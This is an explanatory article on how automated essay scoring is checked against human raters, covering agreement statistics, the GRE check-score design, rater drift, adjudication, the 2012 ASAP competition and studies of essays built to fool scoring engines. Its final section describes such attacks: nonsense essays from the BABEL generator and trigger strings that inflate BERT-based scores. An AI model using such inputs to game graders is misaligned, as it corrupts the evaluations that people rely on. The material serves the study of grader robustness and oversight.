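# Human Review of Automated Grading: What Essay Scoring and Teacher-Edited AI Feedback Show about Overseeing AI Graders

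## How machine scores are checked against human ones

Automated essay scoring is the use of software to score written answers. Testing organisations have worked on it since the 1960s, mainly because essays are slow and expensive to mark by hand. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) puts the number of essays written for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, at more than 1.3 million in 2012. The software, called a scoring engine, makes mistakes. Testing organisations have therefore spent decades working out how human raters, people trained to score answers against a written rubric, should check it.

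AI developers now face a similar problem. Training and testing a language model takes more judgements of its output than people can supply, and some of that output is too long or too specialised for a person to check quickly. So developers use model graders, which score another model's output, and critic models, which write criticisms of that output for a person or a training process to use. People have to find the mistakes these models make too. In both settings, it matters a great deal whether the person judges before or after seeing the machine's answer.

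### What a scoring engine does

Ellis Page wrote the first essay-scoring program, Project Essay Grade, in 1966. According to *Toward Theoretically Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* (Bennett and Ben-Simon, 2005), it measured about 30 surface features, such as average sentence length and the number of paragraphs. Page used these features as stand-ins for qualities of writing he could not measure, and he used multiple regression to find the weights that best predicted human scores. Later engines kept the procedure and improved the features. Human raters score a training sample of up to several hundred essays, the program finds the features and weights that best predict those scores, and developers test the result on a second sample before using it on new essays. Today's general-purpose language models can grade without a training sample. A user supplies the essay, usually with a rubric, and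 asks for a mark.

A scoring engine of this kind is fitted to human scores and has no separate way to measure the quality of the writing, so nearly every check on it begins with a person reading the same essay.

### Four review arrangements

| Arrangement | What the person sees | Whose score counts |
|---|---|---|
| Blind second reading | The essay, without the machine's score | Both, usually as an average |
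| Check score | The essay, without the machine's score | The person's only |
| Read-behind with routing | The essay, without the machine's score, for a fraction of essays | The machine's, except where a person has read the essay |
| Draft review | The essay and the machine's output | The person's final version, which started as the machine's |

In a blind second reading, a human rater and an engine score the same essay independently. If the two scores are close, the testing programme combines them. If they differ by more than a set amount, the essay goes to another rater, a step called adjudication. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a manual from the organisation that runs the GRE, describes a programme in which a second human scores the essay if the gap is more than one point, and the reported score is then the average of all three. Massachusetts gives every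 grade 10 essay on its state test one computer score and one human score, according to the state education department's guide *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*.

An engine can also be used to check human scores. Its score, called a check score, is not reported to the student and is used only to trigger another human reading when it differs too much from the first human score. ETS suggests this design when there is too little evidence for an engine to let its score count toward the result. But the manual warns that an engine that agrees poorly with human raters is also a poor check, because it misses bad human scores and sends good ones back for an unnecessary second reading.

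In read-behind scoring, the engine scores every essay and people then score a sample. In Massachusetts, the sample is 10% of essays in grades 3 to 8. Routing adds rules that select particular essays for human scoring, typically unusual ones or those the engine scored with low confidence. *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a Texas Education Agency technical report on the state's reading and writing tests, describes a procedure in which the raters do not see the engine's score and their score replaces it.

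Having humans score a random 10% of essays gives a fair estimate of how often the engine errs across all essays, but it can correct only about a tenth of the errors. Using rules to route essays to human readers corrects more errors per essay read if the rules are good, but it doesn't detect errors in scores the engine gave with high confidence.

In draft review, a language model writes feedback on student work, and the teacher accepts, edits or rejects it before the student sees it. The teacher formally makes the final decision but is at risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Unchanged drafts are also hard to interpret. Two matching blind scores support each other, but when a teacher sends a draft unchanged, the draft may have been good or the teacher may have been in a hurry, and the record looks the same in both cases.

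A small episode in Bennett and Ben-Simon suggests that experts can move towards a machine's answer once they see it. The researchers asked two committees of writing specialists how heavily a scoring engine should weight each dimension of writing. At first the committees' answers were closer to each other than to the weights produced by statistical fitting. Then one committee saw the statistical weights, and its answers moved towards them. The engine built on that committee's judgement behaved much like the purely statistical versions, while the other committee's engine agreed with human scores considerably less often. Two committees are too few to separate deference from reasonable learning, but in either case the informed committee's opinion was no longer independent.

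### Measuring agreement

*Exact agreement* is the share of essays to which two raters give the same score. The measure is simple, but it can be inflated when most essays get the same score. If human raters give 80% of essays a 2, an engine that gives every essay a 2, regardless of its content, reaches 80% exact agreement.

*Quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK) corrects for this. It compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement chance would produce, and it weights each disagreement by the square of its size:

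$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays that the human scored $i$ and the engine scored $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. It equals the number of essays the human scored $i$, times the number the engine scored $j$, divided by the total number of essays. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0, so the engine that always answers 2 gets 0. Because the difference between scores is squared, a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss.

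The *standardised mean difference* (SMD) shows whether the engine or the human rater is harsher overall. It is the engine's average score minus the human average, divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores.

The usual thresholds come from three ETS researchers. In 2012 Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, published guidelines for using engines alongside human raters on high-stakes tests. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, list the rules that practitioners took from them:

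- QWK between engine and human of at least 0.70
- QWK no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters
- SMD within 0.15 in either direction

The rough rationale for the 0.70 figure is that, at about that level, half of the variation in scores comes from the scoring model and half from error. The 0.10 rule exists because human raters also disagree, sometimes badly. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites older research on UK psychology degrees, in which correlations between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units. Texas uses the same thresholds and adds one for exact agreement, which should fall no more than 5.25 percentage points below the human-human rate.

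ETS treats thresholds such as 0.70 as checkpoints in a wider decision and says they should not be used as pass/fail gates. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) still gives 0.70 as the generally acceptable level for operational scoring.

General-purpose language models often fall short of a QWK of 0.70. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, gathered 65 studies from 2022 to August 2025 and found QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97, many below 0.70. Most of those studies used GPT-4 or older models. Newer models also fell below 0.70 in a study by Corsi and colleagues, who had three models that were current in March 2026 mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, with no marked examples to learn from. The highest QWK for any model or combination of models was 0.616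 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. The universities had kept only one final mark per assignment, so nobody could apply the 0.10 rule, which needs two human readings of the same work.

### What a passing engine can get wrong

Suppose a human rater and an engine both score 100 essays on a scale from 1 to 3.

| | Engine: 1 | Engine: 2 | Engine: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
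| **Human: 1** | 24 | 5 | 0 | 29 |
| **Human: 2** | 5 | 32 | 5 | 42 |
| **Human: 3** | 0 | 5 | 24 | 29 |
| **Total** | 29 | 42 | 29 | 100 |

The two raters gave the same score to the 80 essays on the diagonal, out of 100, so exact agreement is 80%. Scores for the other 20 differ by one point, so the observed disagreement is 20 × 1 = 20. With the same totals, chance alone would put 48.72 essays one point apart and 16.82 two points apart. The expected disagreement is 48.72 + (4 × 16.82) = 116, and QWK is 1 − 20/116, or 0.83. Both raters average 2.00, so SMD is 0, and the engine meets all the usual standards.

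Suppose the engine gives a 1 to two of the essays that both raters scored 3, the largest error possible on this scale. Observed disagreement rises by 2 × 4 to 28, expected disagreement stays at 116, and QWK falls only to 0.76. The engine's average drops to 1.96, for an SMD of about −0.05. The engine still meets the 0.70 rule and the SMD rule comfortably. It would break the 0.10 rule only if two human raters reached a QWK above about 0.86 on the same essays. A third such error would still leave QWK at 0.72. In a state that tests a million students, a 2% rate of such errors would mean that 20,000 top essays received the bottom score.

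An engine with quite different faults can earn the same QWK. Give it no two-point errors at all but 28 one-point errors, seven in each of the four adjacent cells, and keep the totals as they were:

| Engine | Exact agreement | QWK | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 0.83 | 0 |
| Two essays wrong by two points | 78% | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| 28 essays wrong by one point | 72% | 0.76 | 0 |

Most students would prefer the engine in the bottom row, since it never confuses the best work with the worst, but it ranks last on exact agreement. *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, from the US testing consultancy Center for Assessment, notes that agreement statistics cannot establish how much rater error a set of scores contains, or of what type. A person has to look at the individual disagreements and read those essays to find the two with disastrous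 scores.

SMD can also hide large errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. When Corsi and colleagues averaged their three models' marks, the overall average was only two to three points below the human average at each university, on a 100-point scale. Yet the averaged marks were 11.6 points too high for work that humans had marked below 50, and 11.9 points too low for First-class work. Any imperfect predictor produces some of this shrinkage towards the middle, but it still affects students at either end of the scale most.

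Casabianca and colleagues mention a real test item on which the engine had a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, both excellent. The engine did less well at predicting each answer's "true" human score, meaning the average it would get from a great many raters. It got 0.25 on a measure where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than giving every answer the average score.

### Agreement and validity

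Agreement means that two raters give the same score. Validity means that the score measures what the test is meant to measure, such as the ability to build an argument. An engine can agree with human raters even if its scores have little validity. If better writers in a given year also tend to write longer essays, an engine that mostly counts words will agree with human raters quite well until students learn that it rewards length.

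Zhang listed argumentation, critical thinking and the truth of factual claims among the things that the scoring engines of 2013 could not directly assess. Language models are much better equipped to respond to content, but their marks may still rest on different evidence from human marks. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, nearly all of them linguistic, such as vocabulary, sentence structure and writing errors. Human marks correlated reliably with five of these features, while the combined marks of three language models correlated reliably with 20. Part of that gap is statistical, because averaging the models' marks reduces noise and makes correlations easier to detect. The pattern was also much weaker at Nottingham than at the other two universities. Still, two markers can give the same mark for different reasons, and agreement statistics cannot detect this.

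Human scores are an imperfect standard. Zhang notes that raters may avoid the ends of the scale, let one striking quality colour the whole judgement, or drift in their standards over a long scoring session. An engine trained on their scores can pick up these habits, which raises its agreement with them. An engine can even agree with human raters better than they agree with one another. In a 1995 study that Bennett and Ben-Simon tabulate, the scores from Page's program correlated 0.74 on average with those of six human raters, whose own scores correlated 0.65 with each other. A model fitted to many people's scores smooths out their individual quirks but not a bias they all share. Blind second readings, check scores and read-behind all work by exposing disagreement, so they cannot reveal a mistake that the rater and the engine both make.

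For this reason, Williamson and colleagues made agreement with human scores only one of five kinds of evidence for an engine. They also asked whether the engine's abilities fit the purpose of the test, whether its scores track independent measures of the same skill, such as course grades or teachers' ratings of their students' writing, whether the scores hold up across different tasks and test forms, and how they affect test takers, including particular groups of them. Bennett and Ben-Simon found that studies using independent measures were less common than studies of agreement, and that most of them were encouraging but incomplete.

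## The GMAT, GRE and TOEFL: a machine as second reader

ETS's scoring engine, e-rater, entered high-stakes testing as a substitute for one of two human readers. Testing programmes had traditionally paid two people to read each essay because one reader's score is not very reliable. In 1999 the GMAT, an admissions test for business schools, began pairing one person with e-rater instead. The GRE did the same in 2008, and the TOEFL, a test of English for people who want to study in English, had done so by 2013. A person still read every essay on all three tests, but the tests differed in whether the machine's score counted.

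Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000), in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, report that the early engine could extract 50 to 60 features from an essay. For each essay question, a regression kept the 8 to 12 that best predicted human scores. Some features measured sentence structure, such as the number of subordinate clauses. Others counted cue words like "in conclusion" as signs of organisation. The engine measured content by how closely an essay's vocabulary resembled that of essays people had scored highly. Attali and Burstein, in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater V.2*, present a later version with a small set of features and a single scoring model for all the questions on a test.

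### Two ways to use the machine's score

On the GMAT and the TOEFL, e-rater supplied a *contributing score*, one of the two scores in a blind second reading. If the two scores were too far apart, the essay went to adjudication. Zhang notes that a programme can also choose the weights, for instance two-thirds for the human score and one-third for the machine's.

On the GRE, e-rater supplied only a check score. Test takers wrote two essays, an "issue" essay defending a position and an "argument" essay criticising someone else's reasoning. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test*, a collection of ETS studies, set out the procedure for each essay:

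1. A human rater gives the essay a whole-number score from 0 to 6.
2. The engine gives it a score on the same scale, with decimals.
3. If the two are within half a point, the human score stands and the machine's score disappears.
4. If they are further apart, a second person reads the essay, and the two human scores are averaged.
5. If the two people differ by more than a point, a third person reads it.

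Because human scores are whole numbers, step 3 amounts to asking whether e-rater's rounded score matches the person's exactly. Here is how the two designs would treat the same essays, assuming equal weights and a one-point limit for the contributing score:

| Human | e-rater | Contributing score | Check score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 | Reports 3.2 | Reports 3 |
| 3 | 3.8 | Reports 3.4 | Second person reads |
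| 3 | 4.6 | Another person reads | Second person reads |

The half-point limit is strict and sends many essays to a second human reader. *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012), the study behind the limit, led ETS to expect that about 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays would still need a second person. At those rates, 100 issue essays take about 141 human readings, compared with at least 200 when two people read every essay.

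The contributing score would have been cheaper, and on average it was also slightly more accurate. In a 2004 study that Wendler and Bridgeman include, Bridgeman looked at 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing test twice. He treated the all-human score from one sitting as the standard and tried to predict it from the other sitting, scored in four different ways:

| Readers per essay | Within half a point of the standard | Within one point |
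|---|---|---|
| One person | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| One person, with e-rater as a check | 75.5% | 93.9% |
| Two people | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One person averaged with e-rater | 77.7% | 94.2% |

At the half-point level, the check score provided about 70% of the benefit of a second human reader. Averaging in the machine's score did better than adding a second human.

Human raters look better when the standard comes from outside the test. Powers and colleagues compared prospective graduate students' essay scores with other evidence of their writing, including coursework samples graded by trained raters. One human rater's essay scores correlated 0.31 with those grades. Adding e-rater raised the correlation to 0.33, while adding a second human rater raised it to 0.38. The study used the early version of e-rater, but the comparison suggests that a second human rater contributed something about writing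 quality that e-rater did not.

### Why the GRE chose the check score

ETS rejected the contributing score for the GRE because of its effect on particular groups. Ramineni and colleagues compared e-rater's scores with human scores on more than 750,000 essays and found almost identical averages overall, with a standardised mean difference of 0.01 for issue essays and 0.02 for argument essays. But for test takers in China, e-rater's average on issue essays was as much as 0.60 standard deviations above the human average, and for African American test takers, its average on argument essays was up to 0.18 standard deviations below. ETS chose the half-point limit because at that level no group's final scores differed enough to break its fairness rules.

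Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali found the same pattern in a 2012 study, which Wendler and Bridgeman summarise. On issue essays from mainland China, e-rater averaged 3.74 and human raters averaged 3.29. If ETS had averaged the two, the group's mean score would have risen by about 0.2 points before any adjudication. Essays from Taiwan showed no comparable gap, although the two places share a language, so the researchers looked for a cause in how people prepared for the test. They suspected that coaching schools had students memorise long stretches of generic, grammatical prose. Testing specialists call this *shell text* because it is a ready-made frame to which students add a few words about the topic. Human raters had instructions to mark down off-topic text, but e-rater could not recognise it. The gap was smaller on argument essays, where memorised prose is harder to fit in, which supports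 the explanation but does not prove it.

In a later ETS study, 4,005 issue essays from mainland China were longer than average and contained more language errors, but they scored higher on e-rater's measures of organisation and vocabulary. Expert raters then rescored about 400 of the essays with the largest differences between human and e-rater scores, written by test takers from China and Taiwan and by African American test takers. The raters judged that e-rater penalised language errors too lightly, gave too much credit for length and occasionally gave too little credit for content.

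Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, trace part of the problem to how humans and e-rater combine evidence. People appeared to use conditional rules, while e-rater added up weighted features. For example, a person might decide that an essay that never addresses the question cannot score above 2, however well it reads. In a weighted sum, enough length and vocabulary can make up for a missing argument.

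A gap between averages does not establish whether the human raters or e-rater were wrong, and Ramineni and Williamson left open the possibility that human scoring was partly at fault. The spread of scores in the earlier figures gives some support to that possibility. Human scores for the mainland Chinese essays had a standard deviation of only 0.58, compared with 0.76 for e-rater's scores of the same essays and 0.78 for human scores of essays from India. The Chinese essays may really have been more alike, but raters who recognise a memorised style may also stop looking for differences between the students who use it.

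### What the check score lets through

ETS used e-rater's score only as a check, so its inflated scores led to extra human readings but were not included in the reported scores. When a memorised essay got a 3 from a person and a 4.2 from e-rater, a second person read it, and the reported score was the average of the two human scores.

The protection was incomplete, though, because e-rater still determined which human scores got a second reading. Suppose that memorised essay deserves a 3 and e-rater gives it a 4. If the rater gives it a 3, the gap triggers a second reading. If the memorised prose also impresses the rater, who gives it a 4, the scores match and the 4 stands. A biased check can therefore flag accurate human scores while missing those with the same bias. On argument essays by African American test takers, the same mechanism would instead let some human scores stand that were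 too low. ETS's simulation of the full procedure found no group differences of concern, so the effect on the GRE was probably small.

Zhang warns that sophisticated words and long memorised passages can sway human raters as well as engines. Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani concluded that human raters had given content little weight, after comparing a version of e-rater that ignored the essay's topic with one that included two measures of topic vocabulary. Adding those measures raised the engine's correlation with human scores only from 0.79 to 0.80 on issue essays, and from 0.76 to 0.79 on argument essays. Their conclusion goes further than the data allow, since a rater can reward good reasoning in ordinary words and vocabulary counts would miss it. But to the extent that it is true, neither e-rater nor a second person trained on the same rubric would mark down a fluent essay with little content.

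ETS used other methods against memorised text. It built software that compares each essay with those of other test takers and finds closely matching passages. It also rewrote the essay questions so that each gave a specific instruction, such as to examine an argument's unstated assumptions, which a general-purpose memorised essay would not follow.

### Who checks the human raters

Raters can also develop the same error over time through *rater drift*, a change in how they interpret and apply the scoring criteria. If a whole pool of raters becomes slightly more lenient over a year, any two of them will still agree, and an engine retrained on their scores will agree with them too.

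Testing programmes try to prevent drift with calibration sets, which are essays with agreed scores that raters must mark accurately before they start work. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, studied how often raters need to do this. They had 46 experienced raters score up to 630 essays each. The benefit of calibrating on the first day lasted through at least three days of scoring, so they concluded that GRE raters probably did not need to calibrate every day. The essays may not have had the same mix of scores as those in live scoring.

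To detect drift during scoring, programmes mix already-scored essays in with the live ones, where raters cannot tell them apart. In 2012 ETS did this with the GRE essays of 1,308 people who had taken the test the previous autumn. Raters gave them an average score of 3.53 in March and 3.56 in August, so the standard had hardly changed.

Seeded essays also measure accuracy if experts have set their scores, and they can expose an error even when the rater, a colleague and the engine all agree on it. According to the Center for Assessment, programmes use the results to decide whether to retrain a rater, rescore their work or dismiss them. Corey Palermo of the scoring company Measurement Incorporated recommends this kind of check over agreement between raters, partly for reasons of fairness (*The Quest for Consistency*). State testing programmes commonly have a second rater score only 10 to 20%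 of answers. If they also correct the disagreements, students in the sample get a more careful score than students outside it. The GRE avoided this problem because e-rater checked every essay.

Judging raters by how often they agree with colleagues can also pressure them to conform. *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement*, a note on scoring practice, points out that this happens when a programme retrains or dismisses raters who disagree too often. A rater who expects a colleague to give a 4 has a reason to give a 4 too. Seeded essays reduce that incentive because the rater has to match an expert's score instead of guessing what the next rater will do.

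### Does a third reader help?

All of these designs call in another person when two scores conflict. In a 2015 conference paper, the measurement researcher Yoav Cohen called faith in this step the "third rater fallacy", arguing that another reading need not make the final score more accurate.

Suppose an essay deserves a 4, and two raters give it a 3 and a 5, which average to the correct score. A third rater then gives it a 5. Under a common rule, which the GRE used when it had two human readers, the programme averages the two closest scores and reports a 5, so adding the third rater makes the final score one point too high.

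A little algebra shows that this is more than an unlucky example. Write each rater's score as the score the essay deserves plus an independent error, $e_1$ or $e_2$. The average of the two scores is wrong by $(e_1+e_2)/2$, and the gap between them is $e_1-e_2$. These are related by

$$\text{Cov}(e_1+e_2,\; e_1-e_2)=\text{Var}(e_1)-\text{Var}(e_2)$$

If the raters are equally reliable, the right-hand side is zero. If their errors also follow a normal distribution, the size of the gap gives no information about how wrong the average is, so essays with large gaps don't need a third reader any more than other essays do.

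Discarding the outlying score makes the average less accurate. Under the same assumptions, if three people read every essay, averaging the closest two scores leaves an error variance 0.64 times that of a single rater, compared with 0.50 for averaging two raters without a third and 0.33 for averaging all three. Yaniv (2018) offers some support for averaging from real essay raters. When professionals scored the same college admissions essays twice, combining each rater's two scores was more accurate than using either score alone.

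The assumptions will sometimes fail. A tired rater may miss a page or enter the wrong number, and a large gap is then good evidence of a mistake. *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays* (Hill, 2001) uses unusually good data to examine how often this happens. In Pennsylvania, more than 1,500 students had each written four essays, and two separate teams of three raters had scored every essay. Hill could therefore apply an adjudication rule within each team and check whether it brought the two teams' scores closer together, as it should have if third readings removed random error.

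| | No adjudication | Third reading after any disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Essays needing a third reading | 0% | 79% |
| Correlation between the teams' scores | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Average difference between the teams' total scores | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Essays that one team passed and the other failed | 14.0% | 13.3% |

Third readings of 79% of the essays made almost no difference. Hill then tried narrower rules that sent a third reader only essays near the pass mark or essays on which the raters disagreed about passing. When pass/fail decisions were based on three essays per student, the teams disagreed about 146 of 1,719 students under the best rule and 150 under the worst. Using three essays instead of one helped far more, cutting disagreement from 12–18% to 8 or 9%. Hill could not detect errors that both teams made from these data, but a third reader with the same training would be unlikely to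 fix those either.

Adjudication can still make scoring look much more reliable than it is. *The Miscalculation of Interrater Reliability* (Szafran, 2017) describes a university that calculated the agreement between its raters after replacing outlying scores with a third rater's. The reported reliability on one dimension of writing was 0.69, but it was only 0.09 when calculated from the original two raters' scores. When Szafran put random numbers through the same procedure, the average reliability was 0.64. An agreement figure therefore means little unless it comes from the original scores, before any disagreements were resolved.

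The fallacy is less of a problem for the GRE's check score, because only the human score counts there. The error that matters is the person's own, $e_1$, and its covariance with the gap is $\text{Var}(e_1)$, which is positive. So when a person and an independent engine disagree, the person's score is more likely to be wrong than usual. The GRE procedure also averaged the second human score with the first instead of using it to throw out the first. Bridgeman's results fit this account, since selective rereading captured most of the benefit of having two people read everything. Disagreement is a weaker sign of human error where the engine is unreliable, as with memorised essays.

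### Current practice

The GMAT no longer has an essay, and since September 2023 the GRE has had one instead of two, so the figures above describe older versions of both tests. *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System* (Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis, 2025) reports that high-stakes language tests that use automated scoring still usually combine it with human marking. Some high-stakes tests still rely entirely on human markers, and few score writing without any human involvement.

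LanguageCert, an English-testing organisation, normally has two people mark each writing task. Its new engine combines measured features of the text with BERT, a language model that represents the meaning of words in context. The developers preferred this approach to a generative model such as ChatGPT because they expected it to give more predictable scores. They compared the engine's scores with human scores for 2,394 test takers, who each wrote two tasks. The engine and human scores correlated at 0.87 on both tasks. They differed enough to require a senior examiner under LanguageCert's rules on about 1.5% of scripts, compared with the usual rate of about 10% between two human markers.

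Those two percentages are not directly comparable, as Coniam and colleagues acknowledge. The human scores were final scores, mostly averages of two markers' scores, and a senior examiner had already settled the worst disagreements. Any competent marker, human or machine, would differ less often from such a score than from a single marker's first score. The engine also avoided extreme scores. On the first task, its scores ran from 4 to 28 out of 32, while human scores ran from 1 to 32, so even the best scripts did not get full marks from it.

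LanguageCert has planned a second study with several independent human raters per script, and a third on differences between groups of test takers. The third may matter most, because on the GRE the gap for test takers from mainland China did not show in e-rater's overall average.

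## The 2012 scoring competition and the essays written to fool engines

Much of the public confidence in scoring engines goes back to the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a 2012 competition sponsored by the Hewlett Foundation. Nine vendors, among them ETS, Pearson and CTB/McGraw-Hill, scored state-test essays that people had already marked. Mark Shermis, then dean of education at the University of Akron, and the data scientist Ben Hamner compared the two sets of marks and concluded that engines could produce scores similar to human ones. The university went further in its press release, claiming "virtually identical levels of accuracy".

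The competition used 22,029 essays from six states, divided into eight sets with one question each. Vendors trained their engines on 60% of the essays, and the published comparison covers a test sample of 4,343. The figures below come from the original report, as given in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (Perelman, 2024). Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, first presented the critique in 2013. Set 2 appears twice because raters gave those essays two separate scores.

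| Essay set | Exact agreement: two humans | Exact agreement: median engine | QWK: two humans | QWK: median engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, argument | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 2, argument (ideas and style) | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2, argument (grammar and spelling) | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 3, response to a reading | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 4, response to a reading | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
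| 5, response to a reading | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 6, response to a reading | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 7, narrative | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 8, narrative | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The median engine beat the two humans on five of the nine scores by QWK, but on only two by exact agreement. Neither comparison is quite fair. On set 1, each person gave a score from 1 to 6, while the engines had to predict the sum of two such scores, which has eleven possible values and is harder to match exactly. QWK favors the engines, since Perelman cites research showing that it tends to rise as a scale gains more points.

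### The dispute over the human standard

Perelman's main complaint is that Shermis and Hamner held humans and engines to different standards. They compared each human rater with the other human but each engine with the official score, which on most sets came from both humans' scores.

As with LanguageCert's engine, an average of two raters' scores is an easier target than one rater's score. How much easier depends on how well the raters agree. If their scores are equally spread out and the engine correlates equally well with both, then

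$$r_{\text{engine, one rater}} = r_{\text{engine, average}} \times \sqrt{\frac{1 + r_{\text{two raters}}}{2}}$$

On set 1, the median engine's correlation with the official score was 0.80, and the two humans' correlation with each other was 0.73. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.74 between the engine and a single rater, which reduces the engine's lead from 0.07 to 0.01. On the two narrative sets, its leads of 0.06 and 0.09 shrink to 0.02 or less.

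On sets 3 to 6, the official score was the higher of the two human scores whenever they differed by a point. It therefore averaged 0.12 to 0.18 points above the raters' scores, on scales of four or five points. An engine trained on official scores can learn to round up, while a human rater had no reason to. The published scoring rules for sets 3 and 4 did not mention this practice, and Perelman found it by examining the training data.

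Set 2 offers the cleanest comparison because the first rater's score was the official one and the second rater's score had no influence on it. The second rater and the engines were therefore all trying to match the same score. On ideas and style, the second rater reached a QWK of 0.80 and the best of the nine engines reached 0.74. On grammar and spelling, the second rater reached 0.76 and the best engine reached 0.69. Taken together, the results suggest that a typical engine was about as good as one human rater on some questions and clearly worse on others.

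Shermis told Inside Higher Ed in March 2013 that Perelman's criticisms mostly did not make sense, and that he himself was at least doing research while his critics did little. He conceded that he had not run a regression analysis, which the vendors had ruled out as a condition of letting him test their software. Perelman also objected in his paper that the study reported no significance tests, although nine engines, nine sets of scores and five statistics gave 405 chances for an engine to look good by luck.

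It was also questionable whether these essays tested writing. Answers in five of the eight sets averaged between 99 and 173 words, and the organisers had removed all paragraph breaks. Raters of sets 3 to 6 scored how well students understood a passage. One question asked what obstacles the builders of the Empire State Building faced in trying to let airships dock there, and the scoring notes listed the acceptable obstacles. Perelman, whose only programming class was in 1967, thought he could write a program that scored these answers well by counting key words.

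He also argued that engines give too much credit for length and wordiness, and that teachers would soon train students to write that way. Agreement figures cannot settle whether engines overvalue length because, as the first section explained, longer essays are often better. Testing his claim requires long essays that are bad or short essays that are good.

### Essays written to fool an engine

ETS commissioned essays meant to fool its scoring engine, e-rater. For *Stumping e-rater*, published in 2001, Donald Powers and colleagues invited people to write GRE essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. An annotated bibliography from NCTE, the US association of English teachers, lists the challengers as writing specialists, linguists, language-testing experts and software experts. Two trained human readers scored the same essays, and a challenger succeeded if their scores differed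 widely from e-rater's. The challengers were better at getting scores that were too high, which a test taker would want, than scores that were too low.

In 2014 Perelman and three collaborators wrote a program to generate essays meant to fool scoring engines. The Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language generator (BABEL) produces meaningless essays with perfect spelling and obscure vocabulary. Perelman reported that commercial engines gave these essays high scores, which he attributed to the engines rewarding difficult words.

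In the most systematic test, *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) used the ASAP essays to examine three neural scoring models, one of them built on the language model BERT. The models' average QWK ranged from 0.74 to 0.78, so all three would have passed the usual 0.70 threshold. The researchers looked for *overstability*, where the score barely changes despite large changes to the essay, and *oversensitivity*, where small changes to the essay shift the score a great deal.

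They found overstability almost everywhere they looked:

- The BERT model kept 95% of its original QWK after the researchers deleted a quarter of the words in each essay, starting with those that contributed least to the score.
- Putting the sentences in random order changed scores by only 2% to 10%, depending on the model. Of the scores that changed, about half went up.
- The three models originally gave one essay 25, 16 and 4 points out of 30. After the researchers cut it to 40% of its words and shuffled them, it got 26, 15 and 5.
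- A false statement at the start of another essay raised two of its three scores by a point and left the third unchanged.

To test for oversensitivity, the researchers searched for short strings of words that would change any essay's score. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" to answers to one question made one model raise every score, by half the scale on average. Finding such a string requires access to the model's internals, but students can use it without that access. Many strings also worked on other questions, so a coaching school that obtained one could sell it to every student.

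Two expert raters then compared altered essays with the originals, 50 for each kind of fault. In every overstability test except the near-synonym swaps, they agreed perfectly that the altered essay should lose marks, and often they could not understand it. For the near-synonym swaps, they recommended a lower score in 78% of cases. They also thought that essays with added trigger words should score slightly lower, although the model had scored them much higher.

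The raters had an easier job than raters in a live test, because they saw both versions and only had to decide whether the score should change. A tired rater might miss a false fact in the fourth paragraph but would be very unlikely to miss a page of shuffled words.

Singla and colleagues found that these newer models, unlike the engines BABEL fooled, gave lower scores for rare words such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity" and higher scores for common words such as "celebration". Rewarding obscure vocabulary may therefore have been a fault of particular engines.

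### Why a sample of ordinary essays misses the problem

All three models had been fitted to human scores on ordinary essays. Students who use the right words in such essays nearly always put them in a sensible order, so a model can ignore word order and still predict the scores almost as well. Having people score more essays of the same kind, however carefully, will not expose this shortcut.

Gamed essays are also rare. If one test taker in 10,000 submits one, a validation sample of 500 essays, about the size of an ASAP test set, has a 5% chance of containing any. Even then, one absurd score would barely change QWK. Random read-behind would miss most gamed essays in live scoring too. And validation essays were usually written before the engine was introduced, when students were writing for human raters and had no reason to game a machine.

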